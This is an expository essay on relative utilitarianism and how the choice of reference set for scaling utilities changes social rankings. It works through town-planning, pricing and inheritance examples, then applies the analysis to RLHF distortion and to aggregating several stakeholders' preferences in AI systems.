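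They say no because a dominated option could never be the best choice, however we weighted people's utilities, whereas every option on the frontier is best under some weights. Excluding dominated options also spares a planner from deciding whether to include catastrophes that nobody would choose, and it answers Arrow's 1951 complaint, which was about dominated options.

With this repair, though, a tiny change in one person's preferences can change the winner. Suppose Bo enjoys the quiet of an empty site and puts the vacant lot at 7.02, just above the library's 7. Nothing dominates the lot any more, so it is on the frontier and Ann's range doubles, which halves her weight. The library then beats the market by 1.49 to 1.35. If Bo puts the lot at 6.98 instead, the library dominates it, and the market wins by 1.2 to 1. Under relative utilitarianism the library wins in both cases, because the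 lot always counts.

### Reasons to accept the dependence

A dominated option can also provide information we need. Peitler and Schlag added options to the kindergarten case in which one of the first four children dies. Suppose the survivors in these options get 1,000 toys instead of 1,001. Option y then dominates each added option, because it gives the survivors the same and keeps the other child alive. Scaling over the frontier leaves out these deaths, so the first four children's scales again run from 1,000 toys to 1,001, and x wins by 4 to 1. Relative utilitarianism over the full list still saves the fifth child, because it includes the deaths, which show how little one toy matters.

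This is one case of a general argument for giving up Arrow's independence condition. Maskin, an economist who defends the Borda count, argues that the condition is stricter than necessary. It rules out spoilers, candidates who change the result by taking support from someone similar, but it also prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Peitler and Schlag describe Maskin's proposal as letting the ranking of two options depend on how many other options people place between them.

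That argument supports using preferences about options outside the pair being compared, or even outside the menu, but it doesn't explain why the ranking should change when the menu does. On both Monday and Tuesday, the planner knew how Ann felt about an empty site, and removing that option from the list gave no new information about her.

The usual defence of a ranking that changes with the menu itself is an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices are reasonable, yet they violate condition α, as the town's do. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Peitler and Schlag apply the example to social choice and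 suggest that what is fair may likewise depend on what is feasible.

The guest's behavior is easy to explain without any change in her preferences. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) treat good manners as a constraint. A norm forbids certain options on each menu, and the person only has to choose the best of the rest. The guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but she may not take the last one. We could also say that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts. Neither explanation seems to help the town. No norm forbids building a market when a vacant lot is also an option, and the library is the same building whether or not the lot is on the list.

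In Sen's other example, the menu provides information. Someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea might stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because that offer reveals something about the host. A planner can learn from a menu too, for instance if only people who know that the town can afford a stadium would propose one. But relative utilitarianism assumes that the planner already knows everybody's utilities and what each option involves, so the menu adds no information.

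Fairness might still depend on the menu if it means that everyone should get a decent share of what is possible. On this view, Ann's claim becomes stronger when the stadium is added, because the market then gives her only 0.35 of what she could have had, down from 0.7. Relative egalitarianism fits this view. If the town had to choose one of the four options without a lottery, that rule would keep the market, where the lowest score is 0.35 instead of 0. Relative utilitarianism gives Ann less weight when the stadium is added, so a concern for fair shares favors a different rule.

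The sum has a better defence if we read the scores as votes. Each person has one unit of influence to spread between their best option and their worst. With the stadium on the list, Ann uses half of hers to raise the stadium above the park, so it seems fair that she has less left for the choice between the market and the library. Bo doesn't favour the stadium, so he can use all of his on the three buildings. But with the vacant lot on the list, the rule uses half of Ann's influence to keep the library ahead of the lot, even though the library would win without her because Bo prefers it too. She would use none of her influence there if she could divide it herself.

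## Which options should set the scale

The town's ranking depends on whether an option that nobody can choose still helps to set the scale. Suppose the law forbids leaving the site empty. The market wins if the vacant lot is removed from the reference set, and the library wins if it stays in. Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem for each answer. One leads to menu scaling, in which the reference set is the menu. The other leads to what we can call wide scaling, in which the reference set contains every possible option, available now or not.

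### Two restrictions in Arrow's framework

In Peitler and Schlag's framework, a problem consists of a menu and everybody's preferences over all possible options, including those outside the menu. A rule ranks the lotteries over the menu for every problem. They require the ranking to satisfy expected utility, the Pareto condition and anonymity. They also state Arrow's two restrictions separately. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a change of mind about options outside the menu can't affect the ranking. Menu independence means that removing options from the menu can't affect how the others rank.

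No rule meets all five requirements. The earlier contradiction, in which Ann and Bo both score the library 0.9, relied on both restrictions. Menu independence lets us compare the park and the library as if they were the only options, and independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires us to ignore what Ann and Bo think of the market. We then know only that one of them prefers the park and the other prefers the library, which would also be true if both scored the library 0.1.

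Each restriction is less severe on its own. When all three buildings are on the menu, the planner can use everything Ann and Bo think about all three without violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. Economists often use a stricter version of this condition, in which the ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. According to Peitler and Schlag, Sen proved in 1993 that the stricter version leads to an impossibility even without menu independence.

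They escape the impossibility by weakening one restriction at a time. Each weaker version relies on comparable options, meaning options that lie within everybody's existing range. To get menu scaling, they keep independence of irrelevant alternatives and require menu independence only when the options removed from the menu are comparable to those that remain. To get wide scaling, they keep menu independence and require the planner to ignore a change of mind about an unavailable option only if that option is comparable to the other possible options both before and after the change. In each case, the sum of scaled utilities is the only rule that meets all the requirements.

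Applying the weakened restrictions only to redundant options, which everyone finds equal to the same lottery, would not be enough. Peitler and Schlag show this with a rule that adds 1 to each person's score, finds the lottery where the product of the increased scores is highest, and uses each person's increased score there as their weight. For Ann and Bo that lottery is the market, so Ann's weight is 1.7 and Bo's is 1.5. Adding a redundant option never changes the weights. But the community garden, which Ann scores 0.9 and Bo 0.4, is comparable without being redundant, and adding it changes the weights to 1.9 and 1.4. The version for redundant options was enough for Dhillon and Mertens because they also assumed monotonicity and continuity.

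### Why the weights must be equal

The proof uses what Peitler and Schlag call polar options. A polar option is best for one person and worst for everybody else. If the menu contains only the park and the library, both options are polar, and we can show that the planner must be indifferent between them.

Suppose the planner finds the park at least as good as the library. By anonymity, this stays true if Ann and Bo swap preferences, so that Ann wants the library and Bo wants the park. Now suppose there is a second park and a second library that are not on the menu. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, we can assume any preferences about them, so let everyone find each one exactly as good as its original. Because each matches an option already on the menu, we can add both without changing the ranking of the originals. By the Pareto condition, the planner then finds the second park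 at least as good as the second library.

We now remove the original park and library from the menu. The second park still ranks at least as high as the second library. Since the originals are unavailable, we may change people's preferences about them, and this time we make everyone find the original library as good as the second park and the original park as good as the second library. When the originals return to the menu, the planner must find the original library at least as good as the original park. These changes also restore Ann's preference for the park and Bo's for the library. We began by supposing that the planner finds the park at least as good as the library, so the planner must be indifferent between them.

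The market is comparable, so adding it to the menu leaves the park and the library tied. As before, this tie means that Ann's and Bo's weights are equal.

Most menus contain no polar options, but under menu scaling the planner can imagine some. This lets the proof cover Ann, Bo and Bo's like-minded neighbour, to whom Karni and Weymark's argument doesn't apply. Peitler and Schlag imagine three unavailable options, each of which gives one resident a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. They add these options to the menu, conclude that the three residents' weights must be equal, and then remove the options. The ranking of the original menu therefore uses equal weights, even though Bo and his neighbour agree about everything on it.

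The proof for wide scaling follows the same steps, but the planner has less freedom to imagine preferences. Only comparable options may change, and they must stay within everyone's range.

### The number of possible options

With n people, both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options, though the menu can be much smaller. The proof uses three options at a time. It also keeps one option that is best for everyone and up to n options that are each worst for one person, so that everybody's range stays the same. Another n options are the polar ones, for a total of up to 2n + 4.

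With two residents, the town needs eight possible uses for the site: the three buildings and five others. With 10,000 residents, it needs 20,004, about a third of the number Börgers and Choo require.

Peitler and Schlag also prove that the theorems fail with fewer than 2n + 1 options. Suppose there are only four options for two people. Each option may then be the unique best or unique worst for one of them, as here:

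| | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

No option is comparable to the other three, so the weakened restrictions don't link this problem to any other. A planner could weight each person by the total of their own scores in this problem (2.7 for Ann and 1.3 for Bo) and use equal weights in all others. With a fifth option, at least one option would have to lie within both people's ranges. The proofs don't settle the cases with 2n + 1, 2n + 2 or 2n + 3 options.

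### A ban on price discrimination

Peitler and Schlag apply wide scaling to a monopolist who sells the same product to students and adults. At a price of p dollars, students buy 2,000 − 50p units and adults buy 7,000 − 100p, and production costs nothing. If the firm may charge the groups different prices, it maximises its profit by charging students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans this, the firm charges everybody $30.

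Economists usually judge such a ban by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. For wide scaling, the possible options are all the prices the firm could charge each group, from the cost of production upwards. A group's best option is a price of zero, which would give students a surplus of $40,000 and adults $245,000. Its worst is a price at which no member buys anything, which gives a surplus of $0.

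| | Different prices allowed | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Each student's score | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Each adult's score | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average score, equal groups | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The ban raises total surplus by $11,250, but under wide scaling it lowers the average score and so ranks below having no ban. Wide scaling divides each group's dollars by that group's surplus at a price of zero. When the groups are the same size, this makes a dollar of students' surplus count about six times as much as a dollar of adults'.

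The case for total surplus is that the winners could compensate the losers. The adults gain $18,750 from the ban and the students lose $7,500, so if the adults paid the students any sum between these figures, both groups would be better off. Wide scaling would then favour the ban too, because of the Pareto condition. But governments rarely arrange such payments. Peitler and Schlag argue that without them, adding up dollars is a judgement about whose gains should outweigh whose losses.

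They also object that the judgement depends on the good in which we measure surplus. In a simplified version of their example, a cup of coffee is worth $3 to one person, while a dollar is worth two cups to another. We can give the first person a cup or the second person $2. The cup produces more surplus if we measure in dollars (3 against 2), but the money produces more if we measure in cups (4 against 1). An economist could reply that money is the natural measure because governments tax and pay benefits in it, but this reply again relies on payments that nobody makes.

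The number of people in each group matters for wide scaling but not for total surplus. If we keep the demand figures and change only the groups' sizes, wide scaling favours the ban when students make up less than about 29% of buyers. Menu scaling amounts to a majority vote when the menu has only two options, so it favours the ban whenever students are in the minority. If students make up 40% of buyers, the ban wins under menu scaling but loses under wide scaling.

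Neither scale takes account of why students are willing to pay less. If they are poor, a dollar probably matters more to them, and counting it more heavily seems right. The extra weight is harder to defend if they just have less use for the product.

### A fair share of what there is

Peitler and Schlag recommend menu scaling for bargains because they think fairness depends on what the parties can achieve together. Dividing an inheritance shows why this is attractive. Suppose Ann and Bo inherit a house and its contents, and each would most like to get everything and least like to get nothing. Menu scaling measures each person's share against what there is to divide. If we also counted things they didn't inherit, Bo's desire for a yacht would widen his range and give his preference for the furniture less weight.

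Menu scaling also requires less information. The interviewer has to ask only about options that people could get, and can often check the answers against later choices. Wide scaling may depend on how people would feel about options that nobody will ever offer them. Peitler and Schlag recommend menu scaling for practical reasons when that information is missing.

A very wide scale can bring unrelated attitudes into a decision. Suppose the possible options include early death, so that each resident's scale runs from their own early death at zero to their favourite project, a park or a library, at one. Ann would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death to have the park instead of the library. Bo would accept at most a one-in-ten-million risk to have the library instead of the park. The difference between the park and the library is then ten times as large on Ann's scale as on Bo's, so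 the park wins. But Ann may accept the greater risk only because she fears death less, which is a strange reason to give her more say over a park.

The same kind of comparison gives the right answer in Pearce's kindergarten, where the children's attitudes to death show how little a toy matters. But a child's life is at stake there, unlike in the town's decision about what to build.

### Consistent policy over time

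Peitler and Schlag recommend wide scaling for public policy. They point out that policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions, and that menu independence keeps them consistent with one another.

The familiar paradox of voting from which Arrow started shows how badly menu scaling can do here. Suppose a town has three residents and considers one change to the site each year:

| | Park | Market | Library |
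|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second resident | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third resident | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Each year's menu contains only the existing building and one possible replacement, so menu scaling makes every decision a majority vote. Two of the three residents prefer the market to the library, two prefer the park to the market, and two prefer the library to the park. If these proposals come up in that order, a town that starts with a library replaces it with a market, then a park, then another library, and pays for construction three times. Wide scaling over all three buildings uses the totals in the table every year, so the town builds the market and keeps it.

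This is a strong argument for using one scale throughout a series of related decisions. It doesn't show that the scale must cover every possible option, since any fixed set of options would prevent the cycle. A fixed list that also included a vacant lot would prevent it too, but the town might then choose a different building.

Consistency matters less when a division happens only once, as with an inheritance. The two recommendations therefore fit different kinds of decision, but many decisions are of both kinds. For example, a wage agreement is a bargain, but the employer and the workers will also have to negotiate the next one.

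### Who draws the wider set

Dhillon and Mertens's theorem also supports wide scaling. According to Peitler and Schlag, it implicitly assumes menu independence and leads to the same rule. The theorem concerns one fixed set of options, which serves as the universal set from which every menu comes. In her 1995 working paper, Dhillon follows the same framework, assumes that the set is finite, and interprets it as "some set of 'pure prospects'".

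The axioms don't determine which prospects belong in the set. Relative utilitarianism satisfies them whether the set contains only the three buildings, in which case the market wins, or also the vacant lot, in which case the library wins. The planner can't use the axiom about redundant alternatives to disregard the lot, because Ann finds it worse than every building.

In 2019 Sprumont extended relative utilitarianism to people who disagree about probabilities. His social ranking depends on a reference set of relevant outcomes, which is given as part of the problem. Peitler and Schlag object that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by "handpicking the relevant set as needed". They add that using the menu as the reference set can't solve this. People choose among policies, while the reference set contains the policies' possible results. In the earlier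 example, the developer's offer is one item on the menu, but it could result in either a park or a library.

The objection is serious. A planner who wants the library can include the vacant lot, and one who wants the park can include the nightclub. If the planner can find options that widen one person's range and nobody else's, choosing the set has the same effect as choosing the weights. The axioms that make everyone's weight equal would then rule out very little, because the planner could use the reference set to favour anyone Harsanyi's premises would let them favour openly.

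In a 2023 version of their paper, Peitler and Schlag say that their axioms determine the relevant set, while Sprumont's planner decides which options are relevant. This is true of menu scaling once somebody has fixed the menu. It is less convincing for wide scaling. Their axioms require the scale to cover all possible options, but their theorem takes the set of possible options as given, just as Sprumont's takes the reference set as given.

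In the pricing example, the choice of options can reverse the conclusion. Peitler and Schlag say the options there have natural bounds, because no firm would charge less than its costs. But a government could subsidise either group. Suppose each group's best possible option is a price of zero plus a subsidy worth $200,000 to the group as a whole. The students' range becomes $240,000 and the adults' $445,000. With equal groups, the ban now lowers each student's score by about 0.031 and raises each adult's by about 0.042, so wide scaling supports it. The conclusion changes once the subsidy exceeds about $97,000, even though the government has no plans to pay one.

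Arrow's restrictions can be weakened in many other ways that produce rules between menu scaling and wide scaling. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could adapt the rule to each application could justify almost any choice, so they recommend using only the two rules at the extremes. That leaves fewer ways to cheat, but the planner still has to choose between the two. When students make up between 29% and 50% of buyers, this choice alone determines whether the government bans price discrimination.

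A planner could also fix the reference set before knowing which decisions will come up. *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) describes a common view that social choice rules are like constitutions, and that to avoid arbitrary decisions, a planner must adopt one before asking people for their preferences. Fixing the reference set at that stage too would make it hard to choose a set that favors a particular result. But a set fixed long ago will leave out new options, and whenever the town updates it, the ranking of the old options may change.

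### When the best possible result is unknown

Even an honest planner may not know how wide the set should be. Sprumont gives a medical example with two diseases, A and B, and one patient with each. For each disease, researchers may produce no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, which the patient with that disease scores 0, 0.5 and 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks a good treatment for A alone and a good treatment for B alone equally. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, the good one becomes the best result that the patient with B could get. It then scores 1, and relative utilitarianism ranks it above the good treatment for A.

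Sprumont says this need not be morally wrong. His worry is practical, because society would have to know whether an excellent treatment is possible before it could rank two merely good ones. He thinks the worst relevant outcome is often much easier to identify than the best.

He therefore proposes a rule that needs only the worst. In its simplest form, it measures each person's gain over their own worst outcome and multiplies the gains. This resembles the Nash bargaining solution, but each person has their own worst outcome, while Nash measures everybody's gains from the same disagreement. Since nobody's best outcome enters the calculation, adding a better one can't change how the existing options rank. On the raw scales for Ann and Bo, the products are:

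| | Park | Market | Library | New option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0 | 14 | 0 | – |
| With the stadium | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| With the vacant lot | 0 | 34 | 40 | 0 |

Adding the stadium, which is better for Ann than anything on the original list, leaves the market in front. Adding the vacant lot, which is worse for her than any of those options, still moves the library ahead of the market. A planner who used this rule would only have to worry about the bottom of each person's scale, but could still change the result by adding a terrible option.

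One drawback of the rule is that society's ranking no longer satisfies expected utility. Another is that the product is 0 whenever anybody gets their worst outcome. When the lot is on the list, the park and the lot tie at 0, even though Ann much prefers the park and Bo is indifferent between them. Such ties are why Sprumont's theorem uses a weak version of the Pareto principle.

### Sets without a best or worst option

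Some sets of options have no best option. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that this is normal in economics, where models often put no upper limit on a person's income or consumption. A person who always prefers more then has no best option.

The problem is minor when utility approaches a limit without reaching it. Suppose the menu lets Ann have any share of a piece of land except the whole, and her utility equals her share. She has no best option, because she could always have a little more, but no share gives her a utility above 1. We can use this limit, called the supremum, as the top of her scale and the corresponding lower limit, the infimum, as the bottom. Peitler and Schlag prove a version of the theorem for menu scaling with these limits. They adjust the definition of a comparable option to include one whose utility equals a limit that nothing on the menu reaches.

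Scaling each person's preferences from 0 to 1 assumes that everybody has a best and a worst option among all the possible ones. If someone's utility rises without limit, we would have to divide by an infinite range, so no such scale exists.

We might try to avoid this by setting a high cap on consumption, but the result can depend heavily on the cap. In the earlier example, we divide 100 units between a cautious person with utility √c and a risk-neutral person with utility c. If the cap is C, their scores are √c/√C and c/C. The sum is highest when the cautious person gets C/4 units, or all 100 units if C/4 is more than 100.

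| Cap on possible consumption | Cautious person's share | Other person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 or more | 100 | 0 |

The division changes completely even though there are always only 100 units to divide. Raising the cap lengthens the neutral person's range faster than the cautious person's, so the neutral person's relative weight shrinks towards zero. A planner can't make the choice of cap harmless by setting the cap very high.

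Peitler and Schlag suggest menu scaling where the setting has no natural bounds. They apply it to someone who has a fixed amount to spend over a lifetime, treating the person at each age as a separate individual with their own preferences. Suppose there are two periods, utility in each is √c, and the younger self cares equally about both while the older self cares only about the second. The younger self would like to spend half in each period, and the older self would like everything saved for the second. With both selves scaled over what the budget allows, the sum is highest when the person spends about 15% in the first period and 85% in the second. Consumption also rises over time in their general result, because later spending pleases the earlier selves too. They note that this result assumes people don't care about their past consumption, and leave open whether that is plausible.

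Another way to avoid needing a best option is to pick two fixed levels of consumption and give everyone the same scores at those levels. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Matthew Adler has proposed scoring the worst option 0 and the poverty line 1, with scores above 1 for consumption above the line. This scale doesn't depend on the menu or on how much anyone could possibly consume. But if the poverty line is 36 units, a little extra consumption at the line adds only half as much to the cautious person's score as to the other person's. Fleurbaey and Zuber find it odd to penalise people for disliking risk. The division of the 100 units that maximises the total score gives the cautious person only 9.

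## AI systems that choose for many people

Computer scientists who study voting and fair division often scale people's utilities before adding them. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) describes this as standard practice and collects the reasons for it.

Some of the reasons for scaling have come up already. It makes the result independent of people's units, resembles giving each person one vote, and protects against people who report larger numbers. Aziz adds that we can read a scaled score as the fraction of a person's best possible result, or as the probability that the person will like the outcome. A technical reason, which Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving", is that without a limit on utilities, researchers can rarely prove that an algorithm always achieves a reasonable share of the highest possible total.

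He then offers a justification that doesn't require comparing people. Suppose an option achieves a fraction α of the highest possible total. If we multiply everyone's utility for any other option by α, that option can't dominate the first, meaning be at least as good for everyone and better for someone, because its reduced total can't exceed the first option's. For example, the park's total of 1 is 5/6 of the market's 1.2, so no alternative would dominate the park after losing a sixth of its value to each resident. This stays true if we change the unit of anyone's utility. But the proof works for a sum with any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer equal ones.

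### Scaling to a fixed total

Much of the research that Aziz describes scales each person's utilities to add up to 1 instead of to run from 0 to 1. The two methods coincide when a program divides goods among people and each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. If those values add up to 1, receiving nothing is worth 0 and receiving everything is worth 1, just as in zero–one scaling over all possible divisions.

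The methods differ when people choose a single option for everybody. Suppose we keep each resident's worst building at 0 and scale the other scores to add up to 1. We then divide Ann's scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 by 1.7, and Bo's by 1.5. Now suppose an architect submits a second design for the park, which both residents find as good as the first.

| Total score, scaled to a fixed sum | Each park | Market | Library |
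|---|---|---|---|
| One park design | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Two park designs | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The second design makes the library win, because Ann has to spread the same total over one more building that she likes. With zero–one scaling, the market would still win. A program that uses a fixed total could easily have this problem if it generates many similar candidates.

### Distortion

Many voting rules use only rankings. Researchers use a rule's distortion to measure how much total utility can be lost as a result. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total utility to the total that the rule achieves.

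If a rule uses only the fact that Ann and Bo rank the buildings in opposite orders, each of them might score the market anywhere between 0 and 1. The park always totals 1, while the market could total almost 2, so choosing the park might achieve only about half of the best total. Choosing the market could be much worse, since its total might be close to 0. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of the park and a 1/3 chance of the market keeps the ratio of the best total to the expected total at or below 1.5. Without a common scale, a rule that always picks one building could do arbitrarily badly, because the person who loses out might have a thousand times as much at stake as the other.

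In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply this measure to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses all their comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives every answer a number. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. The paper examines how much average utility users lose when one reward function represents all of them.

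The paper requires everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, but nobody's have to reach either end, so this is not zero–one scaling. It assumes that a user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where β is the same for everyone and determines how reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. Someone with a narrow range will often choose almost at random. The unit therefore comes from the consistency of people's choices, much as it came from just-noticeable differences in Argenziano and Gilboa's work.

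If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so users could end up with 40% of the average utility they might have had. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β, which is twice this minimum when β is large. It can grow exponentially with β when the developer also keeps the chatbot close to its original version, as developers usually do. For some ways of choosing which pairs of answers users compare, RLHF's distortion has no limit even when β is fixed. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. Its distortion stays near β/2 in all these settings.

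These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a follow-up paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Combining learned reward functions

A developer can learn a separate reward function for each person or group and then combine them, instead of fitting one to everybody. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that combining them brings back the problem of arbitrary units. The recent papers discussed here deal with this problem in several ways, but none of the methods in those from 2025 and 2026 chooses the option with the highest sum of people's utilities after scaling each person's from zero to one.

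The closest work is Han, Banerjee and Sun's *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which concerns a single prediction model for several groups. A group's score is 0 if the model predicts no better for that group than a simple baseline, and 1 if the model does as well as the best available model for that group alone. Han and co-authors choose the model whose lowest group score is highest, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their example, a model uses age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota.

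| Method | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest score | 57% | 57% |
| Minimize the largest shortfall in absolute terms | −74% | 82% |

Adding the scores would also favor the first model over the second, by 1.14 to 0.08. But non-white workers had roughly ten times as much improvement available. In units of the white workers' possible improvement, the first model's total gain is about 0.57 + 5.7 = 6.3 and the second's is about −0.74 + 8.2 = 7.5, which reverses the ranking. The objection about unequal stakes therefore applies here too, and here we can measure the stakes. The scale also depends on which models the developer considers. Adding models that use occupation as well as age could improve one group's best model more than the other's, which would change how much each group's errors count.

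Another approach fixes the size of the reward function without reference to the available options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's utility as a weighted sum of an outcome's features. It scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averages the weights across stakeholders. Suppose there are four features, each running from 0 to 1. The utility of a stakeholder who cares about only one feature runs from 0 to 1, while that of a stakeholder who cares equally about all four has weights of 0.5 and runs from 0 to 2. The difference between the second stakeholder's best and worst outcomes therefore counts twice as much in the average. Making the weights add up to 1 instead would give both utilities a range of 1, and would be the same as zero–one scaling if every combination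 of features were possible.

Other researchers use scores that are already bounded. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) train small language models to answer survey questions as people in different countries or American demographic groups would. Each group's reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the model's answers match a prediction of the group's own answers. A reward of 1 means a perfect match, even if no model that serves all the groups could achieve it. Their method gives more weight to groups with low past rewards, so a group whose past reward is 0.1 lower gets about 2.7 times the weight. Compared with averaging, this raised the lowest group's score by up to 28%, but for the smallest model and the demographic groups, maximizing the lowest reward gave a higher average (0.823 against 0.780). Because the weights depend on how well a group is doing and not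 on its range, the method is closer to the concern behind relative egalitarianism.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) also assume that each stakeholder's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and say this loses no generality. That is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one of the rules they consider, because it rescales the rewards anyway. But the assumption does lose generality when rewards are summed, because the result depends on how the designer converts each person's rewards to the common scale.

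Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine objectives instead of people's preferences. They report that some earlier methods subtract a reward function's lowest value, while others subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Moving the zero point doesn't affect which answer has the highest sum. Their own method also subtracts one number from all the rewards for a given prompt, without rescaling them. The zero point matters here because they aim to raise the lowest reward. In one test of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, their model's lowest win rate against the original model was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for an earlier method with the same goal. In another test, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%.

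*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids putting preferences on a common scale by keeping a small set of reward functions, each of which leads to a different way of answering. This suits a chatbot, which can give different users different answers, but it doesn't settle decisions that need one outcome for everyone, such as which building a town should put on its only vacant site.

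### Candidates that the system generates

The town starts with a list of buildings, but a language model has to write its own candidate answers. There are far too many to list, so it usually samples a few and compares those. The sample then tends to become the reference set.

Some systems already work this way, though they scale the outputs of scoring programs or objectives instead of people's utilities. *DARC* (2026) describes a method for choosing among sampled answers to a prompt that scales each program's scores using their mean and standard deviation across those answers. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks slates, or lists of items to show a user, comes closer to relative utilitarianism because it scales each objective from 0 to 1 over the slates sampled for the same request. It then combines the objectives with a weighted geometric mean, which penalizes a low score on any one objective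 more than a sum would.

If we scaled people's utilities over a sample in this way, their weights would depend partly on chance. Suppose everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 over all possible answers, and a person's utilities for k sampled answers are independent and uniformly distributed. The k utilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps, each with an expected length of 1/(k + 1). The distance from the lowest utility to the highest covers k − 1 of these gaps, so

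expected range = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

| Sampled answers | Expected range | Standard deviation of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With only a few answers, one person's range can easily be several times another's, which changes their relative weights by the same factor. It would do no harm if everyone's range shrank by the same proportion.

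For example, suppose the system drafts two designs for the site. On the full scale, Ann gives them 0.50 and 0.55, while Bo gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The first design has the higher total, 1.40 against 0.75. If each person's scores are rescaled over only these two designs, Ann's difference of 0.05 and Bo's of 0.7 both become 1, so the designs tie. If the system then drafts a third design that Ann scores 0.1 and Bo scores 0.5, Ann's range grows from 0.05 to 0.45. After rescaling over all three, the first design beats the second by 1.89 to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about either design.

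Drawing more candidates makes the ranges more stable in this model, because every utility lies between 0 and 1. In practice, a well-trained AI system may produce many similar answers, and a user who hardly cares which one it chooses would still get a full unit of influence. A larger sample is also more likely to include a rare, terrible answer that stretches one person's range far more than anyone else's. Anyone who can add candidates could use them to change people's weights.

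### Single decisions and whole plans

An AI system that acts for people over a long period makes many decisions, and its designer can scale each person's utilities separately for each decision or over whole plans. Suppose the town has built the market, and a system running it for Ann and Bo must decide whether to open on Sundays and whether to allow live music. Ann wants both and Bo wants neither. Getting her way is worth 9 to Ann on Sunday opening and 1 on music, and getting his way is worth 1 and 9 to Bo. Each person's utility for a plan is the sum of the values for the decisions that go their way.

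If the system scales each decision separately, the person who gets their way scores 1 and the other scores 0, so both decisions are ties. If it scales over the four possible plans, each person's range is 10.

| Plan | Ann | Bo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening, no music | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Sunday opening and music | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No Sunday opening, no music | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Music, no Sunday opening | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

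The best plan gives each person the decision they care about more. A system that broke each tie with a coin flip would get an expected total of only 1, and it would choose the worst plan one time in four.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia also consider whole plans, which they call policies. A policy specifies what the system does in every situation, possibly at random. They note that zero–one scaling works over policies too. It requires only the best and worst policy for each person, not a list of every policy, and finding each one is an ordinary planning problem with a single objective.

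Their experiment has five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or the site of an incident. At each step, the system can inspect at most one. In one version, five agents are each concerned about a different warehouse, and each agent's penalties are multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and 5. The researchers compare a policy that maximizes the sum of the unscaled rewards with one that maximizes the lowest quantile among the agents. An agent's quantile is the proportion of all policies that are no better for that agent than the chosen policy.

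| Five agents | Gini index (0 means equality) | Geometric mean of scaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of unscaled rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest lowest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The difference is smaller with ten agents who each care about a random set of warehouses. The Gini indices are 0.20 and 0.06, and the geometric means are 0.57 and 0.65. Adding rewards in arbitrary units can work badly, but we can't tell from these results how relative utilitarianism would do, because Alamdari and colleagues' utilitarian policy adds unscaled rewards. They use zero–one scaling only to report how each agent fares.

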